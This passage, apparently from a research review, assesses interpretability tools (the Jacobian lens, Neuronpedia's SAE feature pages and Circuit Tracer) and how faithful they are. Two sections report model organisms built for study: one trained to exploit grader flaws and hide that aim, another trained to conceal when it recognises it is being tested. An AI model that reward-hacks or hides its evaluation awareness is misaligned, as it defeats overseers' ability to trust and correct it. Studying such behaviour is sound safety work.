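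A swap should also work for any question about the concept. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Sonnet 4.5's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the expected answer ranked first in only 76, or in 101 when the team doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred where the original word was already weak in the readout, so a strong readout is better evidence than a weak one.

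### Words without a role, and roles without words

Some of the most useful results for judging faithfulness are cases where the readout shows a concept the model doesn't need for its task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish without naming the language. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often whether the task was to continue the passage or to name a famous author who wrote in that language. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It didn't need the "Spanish" direction to write Spanish, though a user would reasonably have concluded from the readout that it did.

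The readout also missed information the model used. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When the model was asked to state a line's length, numbers appeared at twenty positions, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not affect where the model broke its lines.

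Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between automatic processing and flexible use of information. They compare the word directions to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information available throughout the brain. The readout can be accurate whether or not that comparison holds, but an empty readout doesn't mean the model lacks the information.

The lens cannot show most of an activation. At any position, about 25 word directions are active above chance, and together they account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. But this small part has a large effect on the model's answers. In another set of 90 questions, the researchers found a direction for each middle step without using the J-lens, then split it into a part made of word directions and a remainder. Swapping the part made of word directions changed the answer in 61 per cent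 of cases. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the relevant word directions fixed.

### Fragments, noise and missing steps

Each entry in a readout is a single token, but many concepts have no single-token name. In a test where a Claude model considered blackmail, the J-lens showed "black" and "ext". "Photosynthesis" appeared only as "phot". The reviewer adds that if a model's vocabulary has only single digits, no single token can represent an intermediate result of 22.

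Gurnee and colleagues built an extension, the template lens, for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they average the activations at the end of short passages that lead up to it. The template lens shows "blackmail" as a whole word, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer too early. Models that describe activations in sentences also avoid the single-token limit, but they take more compute and are more likely to make things up.

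A list of tokens also leaves out how the concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a question about spiders or to one that only mentions them. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* points out that the lens shows the values a model has stored but not how the model computed them. In the arithmetic example, a user sees 21 and then 42 and has to infer the doubling. The reviewer expects the lens to miss some concepts and to show others that the model isn't using. The review recommends using the lens to suggest explanations rather than confirm them, which seems right given the Spanish example.

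Nobody has thoroughly measured how often such false positives occur. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't make sense of some readouts, and can't tell whether these are noise or content they fail to recognise. Nearly all readouts from roughly the first third of the model are like this. Either those layers hold no content that corresponds to words, or the average is too crude to detect such content so far from the output.

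Several later papers try to improve the average. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) argues that most pairs of positions contribute only noise to *J*, and proposes keeping the pairs with the largest effects. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens keeps one matrix per layer but estimates it differently. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested two models that run the same layers repeatedly, and found that the standard method failed on both but worked once the matrix mapped to a different target layer.

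### Comparisons with the older lenses

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known middle steps. The J-lens ranked those steps higher than the other two lenses did on every set. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for recall questions and larger for arithmetic, rhymes and prompts in other languages. On recall questions, removing a J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as removing a direction identified by either of the other lenses. These are good tests because they check for a specific middle step and its effect on the output, though the same team developed the J-lens and chose the prompts.

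Agreement between lenses is harder to interpret. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the logit lens and the J-lens on the model Minerva-7B and found that most disagreements were in the first third of the layers. As the paper acknowledges, a count of disagreements doesn't show which lens is right. Its causal tests used only 25 prompts, 18 of which were the same type.

An independent replication on GPT-2, a family of small models from 2019, found much worse results for the J-lens. On the smallest GPT-2, the logit lens ranked the model's next token higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested. On the next size up, the J-lens's best result across 23 layers was a near tie. The J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead. Using 150 texts instead of 30 to calculate *J* made little difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved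 the J-lens's typical rank for the next token in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but the logit lens still ranked it much higher.

The next-token result agrees with the original paper, in which the J-lens was also the worst of the three lenses at that task. A lens that shows "spider" before the model outputs "eight" should get a poor score for predicting "eight". The result for later tokens is more of a problem, because *J* includes effects on later positions by design. However, the replication didn't look for known middle steps or try swaps, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The results are still a reason to check the J-lens on each new model, especially a small one, before relying on its readouts.

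### A model with a known hidden property

Researchers hope to use the J-lens to find things that a model doesn't write down. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues used it on a model trained to exploit flaws in the automated grader that scores answers during training, and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the J-lens's top 25 tokens at the start of the model's replies, even to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". The J-lens never showed either word for a comparison model without that training, and the logit lens didn't show them for the trained model. However, the trained model had the same hidden aim in every conversation, and the reviewer warns that such narrow training may make a model represent the subject of the training all the time.

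In November 2026, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues set a harder test in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, using a property that changes from prompt to prompt. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and to leave any such belief out of its written reasoning. The sign then showed whether the model had recognised a test. When the instructions said that the conversation wasn't a test, the sign appeared in less than 1 per cent of answers on every dataset checked. When they said that it was a test, the sign was much more common on most datasets.

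The team then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. One variant of the J-lens method took the total probability of words about testing and subtracted that of words about ordinary use. They also tried probes and activation oracles, which are copies of a model trained to answer questions about an activation. The table shows the best version of each method, using activations from just before the model began its reasoning. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen answer with the sign ranks above a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

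| Prompts | J-lens | Best probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with real users | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench, on awareness of testing | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers, also on awareness of testing | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable. The J-lens has the highest median, but that figure comes from the best of 22 readouts, and another readout had a median of only 0.531. The puzzle result may also have little to do with the model's beliefs, because those prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with a score of 0.973.

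The test was unfair to the J-lens in some ways. The team calculated *J* on the original Qwen model but used it on the retrained one, and the model may not yet have recognised a test before it started to reason. But the model relied on obvious cues such as multiple-choice formats, which should have made its recognition easier to detect. Even at the median of 0.717, the J-lens ranks the wrong answer in a pair first about 28 per cent of the time, which is too often to rely on it for judging whether a model took a particular conversation for a test.

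## Neuronpedia's feature pages: labelled components inside a model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits an activation into parts called features, whereas a lens interprets the activation as a whole. Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the public J-lens, gives each feature a page with a short verbal label. A user can look up which features were active at a word and read what each one supposedly stands for.

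### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

SAEs are based on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than an activation has numbers. It can do this by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few directions at a time. An SAE is a small network that tries to recover those directions. Researchers train it on a finished model's activations, usually from one layer. For an activation *h*, it computes

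*z* = *f*(*Eh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

*E* is the encoder, a table that turns the activation into one number *z*ᵢ for each feature. The function *f* sets most of these numbers to zero. *D* is the decoder, which holds one direction *d*ᵢ per feature, and *b* and *c* are constant lists. Written out, the activation is

*h* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *c* + error

The standard training loss penalises both the error and the total amount of feature activity:

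loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …)

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3.1, 4.0), and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If we ignore the constants and set λ to 0.1, the first two features rebuild the activation exactly, with amounts 3.1 and 4.0, for a loss of 0.71. The third feature alone, with an amount of 5, gives (3.0, 4.0). This leaves a small error but lowers the loss to 0.51, so training favours the single feature. Both descriptions fit the activation well, and the choice between them depends on the penalty.

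Real SAEs are much larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on activations from Gemma 2 2B, each a list of 2,304 numbers, with 80 to 320 features active at a time. Some newer designs drop the penalty. TopK, for example, keeps a fixed number of the largest values and sets the rest to zero.

### What a feature page shows

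A program finds a feature's top-activating texts by running the model over a large collection and keeping the passages where *z*ᵢ was highest. Another language model generates the label from some of these passages. The list of promoted tokens comes from applying the logit lens to the feature's direction *d*ᵢ. A steering control lets the user set *z*ᵢ to a chosen value while the model generates text, which changes how much of *d*ᵢ is added to the activation.

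The texts and the label depend on the encoder, while the promoted tokens and the steering depend on the decoder. Because a page puts all four under one heading, readers may draw three separate conclusions: that the features capture the activation, that the label fits the feature, and that the model uses the feature as the label suggests.

### Reconstruction and its limits

The usual test of whether features capture an activation is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

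FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − mean activation‖²)

Researchers also replace *h* with *ĥ*, let the model finish its computation, and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. One of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs for Gemma had an FVE of 0.85. The remaining 15 per cent of the variance is in the error term, which the model can use but which has no feature page.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) treats good reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for a good SAE. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations of 100 numbers by adding up about 20 of 3,200 known directions at a time, then trained four kinds of SAE on them. When all directions were equally common, three of the SAEs reached an FVE of about 0.67 but found almost none of the directions (3 out of 3,200 in one case), while the fourth, TopK, found 99.9 per cent. When some directions were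 much rarer than others, all four reached an FVE of about 0.71, but TopK found 43 per cent of the directions and the others found 7 to 9 per cent.

The second result is less serious than it looks because the rarest directions appeared about once in 300,000 samples, so missing them has almost no effect. The first is more serious. Those three SAEs had found other directions that rebuilt the activations fairly well, just as (3.1, 4.0) could be described in two ways.

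Something similar happens with real models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of them between runs. They conclude that the features are a useful way to break up an activation rather than a full list of what the model "truly" uses.

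Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52 per cent of features recurred in nearly every run and 10 per cent in almost none. Removing unstable features did much less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. As a group, the unstable features covered roughly the same region of activation space in every run, so the SAEs had divided that region differently each time.

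A feature's label partly indicates whether the feature is unstable. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the labels for unstable features and 11 per cent of those for stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from the label alone with an accuracy of 0.88.

### Scoring a label

To test a label, researchers check whether it can be used to predict when the feature will be active. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, GPT-4o mini writes a label from up to 15 top-activating texts. A second copy of the model is given only the label and 100 new texts, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The label's score is the share of correct predictions, so random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

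A label that merely sounds good will fail this test. But the texts that don't activate the feature are chosen at random, so few of them are near misses. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) includes a feature from the open model Pythia 6.9B whose label begins "Nouns and phrases related to economic concepts, development, and business". In each of the three top texts, the feature was active on the word "Development", twice in the name of an authority or corporation. The label could score well against random texts even if the feature never responded to "inflation" or "trade".

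A low score is also ambiguous. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that the method can't easily separate the quality of the label from the interpretability of the feature. A coherent feature with a badly written label may get the same score as a feature that responds to unrelated words.

The score also doesn't measure the feature's effect on the model's output. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) showed this by shuffling the decoder of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Each feature still responded to the same texts but added another feature's direction to the activation. The average label score stayed at exactly 0.790.

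A test called RAVEL did detect the damage. It edits the features active at a name such as "Paris", replacing some of their values with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak in Paris. Shuffling the decoder lowered the RAVEL score from 0.697 to 0.290. Anyone who reads a feature page as an account of what the model does is relying on the decoder, which the label score doesn't test.

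### What a feature does to the output

Steering is the most direct check available on the page. If turning up a feature labelled "legal terms" makes the model write about courts, the feature can affect the output in the way its label suggests. But a high setting may make the model process text in ways it normally wouldn't, and only removing the feature on a particular text can show whether the model's output there depended on it.

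Benchmarks that remove features can also mislead. One that Chanin examined trains a classifier that confuses two attributes, such as profession and gender, then removes the features linked to one of them and measures how much the confusion falls. On artificial data with known features, a perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. This benchmark measures the effect on a separate classifier, so even a sound version wouldn't show how the language model uses those features.

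The list of promoted tokens is meant to give a quick view of a feature's effect. In *Query Lens* (June 2026), Lee, Bang and colleagues argue that both this list and the usual label are incomplete. A label drawn from inputs describes what turns a feature on, which may differ from what the feature does. For example, a feature that responds to an opening bracket might make a closing bracket more likely much later. The list of promoted tokens describes only the direct effect on the output of adding *d*ᵢ to the residual stream, and leaves out what later layers do in response.

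Query Lens includes those responses. With *W*ᵤ as in the lens formulas, the two scores are

ordinary promoted tokens: *W*ᵤ*d*ᵢ

Query Lens, output side: *W*ᵤ*J**d*ᵢ

*J* is the J-lens matrix, computed for one reference text instead of averaged over many. A matching calculation traces the encoder's direction back to the input tokens that would activate the feature most.

To test the lists, Lee and colleagues set each feature to several strengths while a model continued 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that". They recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking and counted how many were also in each method's list of 25. The table gives the average percentage that matched.

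| Model | Ordinary promoted tokens | Query Lens, output side | Query Lens, input side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12.6 | 15.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 6.1 | 10.6 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8 | 9.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 8.3 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

Query Lens does better than the ordinary list on all four models, though not by much on the larger two. The low absolute numbers seem more important for someone reading a feature page, because the ordinary list omitted around nine in ten of the tokens that steering promoted most. The measure is harsh, since "car" doesn't match "cars", and tokens that start near the bottom of the ranking have the most room to rise.

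The last column is evidence that a feature's inputs are a poor guide to its outputs, since the tokens that should turn a feature on were almost never the ones it promoted. This evidence is only indirect for labels, because Lee and colleagues scored lists of tokens. A label such as "words about cooking" could cover both a feature's inputs and its outputs even if the two lists shared no tokens.

GPT-5 nano also rated how well each list fitted a single theme, which is a measure of plausibility, and Query Lens scored higher on every model.

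### Features from networks that have learned nothing

If labels reflect what a model has learned, SAEs trained on a random network should produce features that are hard to label. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared SAEs trained on five versions of each model:

- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
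- the same, but keeping the learned lists of numbers for the tokens
- a control, in which every token got a fresh list of random numbers each time it appeared.

They sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label for each feature, then used the label to judge whether a text had the right tokens marked as active. In the larger models, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored somewhat lower than the trained one. Reconstruction was also similar for the trained and random versions. In a smaller set of experiments, training the SAEs on ten times as much data gave similar results.

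The random features often have an obvious meaning. In the untrained Pythia 6.9B, one responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant people or shoes, and another to "papers". A random network still turns the same token into similar activations each time, and an SAE can pick that up. The control removes this consistency, which explains why its labels fail. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is made of sparse, recurring parts, and that random layers preserve or even strengthen this structure. Their experiments on artificial data offer some support for both ideas but don't show which matters more.

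Even so, some of the labels were poor. After the weights were randomised, one feature was active on "Stark" in each of its top three texts, which contained "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its label describes people or entities that have authority over something.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and this did distinguish the trained model from the random networks. Most features in the random networks responded to one token or a handful. In the trained model, the spread grew from layer to layer, and some features responded to many different words and still had accurate labels. Averaging the label scores obscures these features because it combines them with the many simple ones.

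### Replies to the random-network results

Heap and colleagues argue that a high average label score can't show that the features come from learning, though they don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models. They also note that an SAE may be describing a random network correctly, since such a network does perform some computation. The label "trainers" is true of its feature, even though the network had not learned a concept of trainers.

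Another reply is that the labelling procedure partly explains the results. According to the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers took this view, though they accepted the results as valid. Their point seems right, and it applies equally to the labels on a feature page, which come from the same kind of procedure.

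The kind of data also matters. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, where SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. A useful idea in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, doesn't correspond to any single token in the record of a game, so an SAE can't find it just by tracking its input.

### The dead salmon argument

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* generalises from results like these. In the original brain scan, the researchers tested so many points in the fish's brain that some matched the emotions in the photographs by chance. A standard correction for the number of tests removes these false matches. The paper shows that some parts of a random language model's activations, recorded on 300 sentences from film reviews, likewise correlate with whether a review is positive. Someone who searches tens of thousands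 of features for one that tracks lying or flattery also risks finding a chance match.

The paper treats this as the easy case. It distinguishes four kinds of failure, all of which can affect a feature page. The first is estimation error, where a finding changes with the random seed or the sample of texts. The second is misspecification, where even the best available explanation fits badly, as when much of an activation ends up in the error term. The third is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth is a mismatch between measurement and claim, as when a label score is taken as evidence of how the model uses a feature.

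According to the paper, non-identifiability is the deepest problem because more data won't solve it. One source is that many sets of features can rebuild the same activations, so researchers need tighter limits on what counts as an acceptable explanation. The other is that a model may have several internal routes that could each produce the same answer on its own, and researchers need more targeted interventions to tell them apart.

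The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher states which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors, then reports the uncertainty. For example, a feature label may be reliable for predicting whether the feature will be active on a new text but unreliable for predicting what the model will write if the feature is removed.

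The researcher also compares the result with an explicit alternative. This can be a fully random network, a model with only one part randomised, or a partly trained copy. The last two can show where a result comes from. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end chip for each SAE, so the twenty random copies for the paper's significance test would take about 240 hours. That is feasible for an SAE's developers but not for a visitor to a website.

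### Random baselines in 2026

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and made part of the SAE random. One version kept the decoder's directions fixed at their random starting values, and another kept the encoder fixed at its own. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the decoder's directions move, but only while their cosine similarity to the starting values stayed at 0.8 or more. The table shows results with 160 features active, except for the fixed decoder's causal editing score, which is a range over several settings. The reconstruction and causal editing scores come from different SAE designs, and causal editing was measured with RAVEL.

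| SAE | Variance explained | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen version also nearly matched the trained SAE on label scores (0.87 against 0.90). The versions with a completely fixed part did clearly worse on both measures in the table, so the abstract's claim that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs" is true mainly of the soft-frozen one. That version is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned part 0.6 times as long as the whole (0.8² + 0.6² = 1).

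They did better on another test. For each of a set of concepts, such as a text's language or topic, the researchers picked the single feature that tracked it best. With 225 features active, the SAE with a fixed random decoder matched the trained one's accuracy of 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. They describe their findings as a criticism of the tests and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

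Chanin went further and randomised both halves of an SAE. Its features still got an average label score of 0.694, against 0.790 for the trained SAE, but its RAVEL score was only 0.291, against 0.697. So the trained SAE had learned something that matters for editing the model's answers, which the label scores only faintly reflected.

Checking whether features recur across SAE training runs is another way to tell learned features from accidental ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the features could still get high label scores, but very few recurred from one run to the next. In the trained GPT-2, a large share recurred. A recurring feature may still have a misleading label, and an unstable one may belong to a region of the activation that every run finds but divides differently. But SAE developers could check recurrence once and publish the result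 beside each label.

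## Circuit Tracer: diagrams of the steps behind one output

A feature page covers one part of a model. To explain a particular output, a user also needs to know which parts contributed to it and how those parts affected each other. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) presented an interactive program for this. It starts from the activation behind a prediction, draws the most important routes back to the input, and divides the change at each step among individual attention heads and MLP neurons. (A neuron is one of the numbers an MLP computes between its two tables.) Users can then examine what a head or neuron does, and need to do so only for those that mattered to the prediction.

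Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes a diagram of neurons hard to read, so Circuit Tracer uses learned features instead. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues released it as open-source software for models of up to 14 billion weights (*circuit-tracer*, 2025), and Neuronpedia offers it on a web page that requires no programming. The method comes from Anthropic, where Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used it to produce diagrams called attribution graphs (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). Each graph covers one prompt and one predicted token. Its nodes are features, input tokens and possible outputs, and its edges show how much each node influenced the next.

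### From a prompt to a diagram

Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". To diagram the steps behind this output, the program first replaces the model's MLP layers with transcoders. A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features stand in for the MLP's computation.

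A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. With *x*ₙ as the activation that enters layer *n*,

*a*ₙ = *f*(*E*ₙ*x*ₙ)

*ŷ*ₙ = *D*₁ₙ*a*₁ + *D*₂ₙ*a*₂ + … + *D*ₙₙ*a*ₙ

Here *a*ₙ lists how active each feature of layer *n* is, and *f* sets values below a threshold to zero. *D*₁ₙ holds the directions that layer 1's features add at layer *n*, and *ŷ*ₙ approximates that layer's MLP output. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises both errors and feature activity.

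The program then holds the attention weights fixed at the values they had on this prompt, along with the numbers the model uses for rescaling. Attention weights normally depend on the activations in a complicated way. Once they are constants, each head just adds up fixed shares of whatever it receives, so the influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

influence of *s* on *t* = *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ

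Here *a*ₛ is the activity of the earlier feature *s*. The weight *w*ₛₜ measures how well the directions that feature *s* adds match what feature *t* responds to, after passing through the residual stream and the fixed attention. For example, a "Dallas" feature with an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 towards a "Texas" feature contributes 2.0, and a "state" feature with an activity of 1 and a weight of 0.6 contributes 0.6. The contributions from all earlier nodes add up exactly to the total input of the "Texas" feature, before *f* applies its threshold.

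Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the program removes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. To measure influence, it rescales each node's inputs to add up to 1 and sums the influence along all routes to the output, using the same series that CAGE uses for pieces of text. Ameisen and colleagues' default settings remove about nine nodes in ten and lose about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour.

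Hundreds of nodes may still remain, and people have to group them. In Circuit Tracer's interface, users click on a node to see its strongest connections and top-activating texts, write a label for it, and merge similar nodes into "supernodes". For the Dallas prompt, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents a small diagram made this way. In it, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", "capital" leads to "say a capital", and "Texas" and "say a capital" both lead to "say Austin". Another route goes directly from "Dallas" to the answer.

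The grouping involves a lot of judgement. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the group that Ameisen and colleagues made for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". They also leave out necessary features that they consider boring, such as one indicating that the prompt is a maths problem. They deliberately don't measure how much of the model's behaviour the simplified diagrams account for, although these are the diagrams most readers see.

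### A diagram of a replacement model

The main difficulty with attribution graphs is that they describe a replacement model, with transcoders in place of the MLPs, that may compute its answers differently from the original. If the transcoders simply replace the MLPs, their errors build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a small 18-layer model, using prompts on which the original predicted the right token with less than 80 per cent confidence. The best replacement predicted the same token as the original for half of these prompts.

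The graphs use a corrected version called the local replacement model. At each layer and position, it adds a correction for the transcoders' error on this prompt. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no label and no inputs of their own. The corrections guarantee that the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, however badly the features describe the computation, so the matching output is not evidence of faithfulness.

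Two scores measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the average share of a node's input that comes from sources other than error nodes, weighted by each node's influence. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes. If every node gets 80 per cent of its input from features or tokens and the rest from error nodes, completeness is 0.8 for a graph of any depth. The replacement score falls as routes get longer, from 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) for two steps to 0.51 for three.

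On a representative prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' graph from a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while the graph from per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. Shorter routes probably explain most of the gap in replacement scores. On another prompt, the average route had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. A completeness of 0.8 per step, compounded over 2.3 steps, gives about 0.60.

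Pruning a graph lowers both scores because removed nodes count as errors. For one acronym prompt, a 236-node graph had a completeness of 0.87, while the default setting left 55 nodes, with a completeness of 0.70. Neither score involves changing anything in the original model, so a graph could score well on both and still show the wrong steps.

### Interventions in the original model

Lindsey and colleagues treat a graph as a set of hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, which makes it harder to adjust the explanation to fit the results. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" features became less active but "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model answer with something other than a capital.

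They also replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model's answer depends on an internal step for the state, the same kind of evidence as the "spider" and "ant" swap with the Jacobian lens. Some swaps needed stronger settings, especially when the replacement wasn't a US state.

Some of the apparent confirmations are weaker evidence. In these tests, the researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so any direct effect on a feature before that layer is bound to agree with the graph. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They also kept attention fixed during the tests, as in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence, which seems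 right, because the procedure doesn't fix those changes in advance.

In broader tests, Ameisen and colleagues found that the influence a graph shows between pairs of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. They then made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so a short link in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain. Larger transcoders, which improve the graph scores, were slightly worse on this test, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more faithful graph.

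### Adding 36 and 59

Addition is a good test case because researchers can check every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced its answer, 95. They also ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to see which sums activated each feature.

The graph shows several paths working in parallel. One handles only the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which promotes sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the answer with varying precision, and one of their features responds to sums near 92. Together, these results give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

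The features for pairs of digits are necessary for a mathematical reason. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a sum of one part that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second. If *h*(*x*, *y*) is that input, then

*h*(1, 4) + *h*(2, 3) = *h*(1, 3) + *h*(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" would need positive values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Those two values have the same total as the values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of the latter must also be positive, and the feature would respond to a sum of 4 or 6 as well. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, such as features for particular pairs, to get from two separate numbers to a general feature for their sum.

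When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened and Haiku answered 98. They point out that 9 plus 9 also ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but the answer was 91. They advise against reading much into the exact numbers.

According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's plain-language account of the research, Claude was asked how it had got 95. It described the method children learn at school, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying.

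Both accounts give 98 for 39 + 59, so the answer doesn't show which one is correct. A better reason to doubt the written explanation is that suppressing the last-digit path left the features for the approximate size mostly intact, whereas in the school method the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones. Still, the graph leaves out part of the computation, so the missing carry is weaker evidence than the paths that the interventions confirmed. Claude also wrote its explanation after giving the answer, and a model can learn to describe carrying from the many texts that teach it without carrying when it adds.

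The complete record of 10,000 sums also exposed errors in the researchers' own labels. They had used ordinary text examples to label one feature as "sums ending in 5", but it was for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They expect such mistakes to be much more common for subjects like refusals, where nobody can list every input.

### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even for those prompts the researchers think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

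Fixed attention is one of the main causes of failure. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but can't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". The graph for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended has a similar gap. It traces the answer B to a feature that responds to text after "(b)", but leaves out how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. The researchers had to investigate further to find three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these play a crucial role.

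Error nodes can also hide nearly all the steps behind an output. Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The graphs also omit inactive features, even though their inactivity may help explain the output. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To explain why Haiku invents a fact about someone, a researcher may need to know why those features stayed off.

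Features are also often narrower than their labels. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so a label like "say 'during'" would be too broad for any single feature.

### Cross-layer transcoders and missing steps

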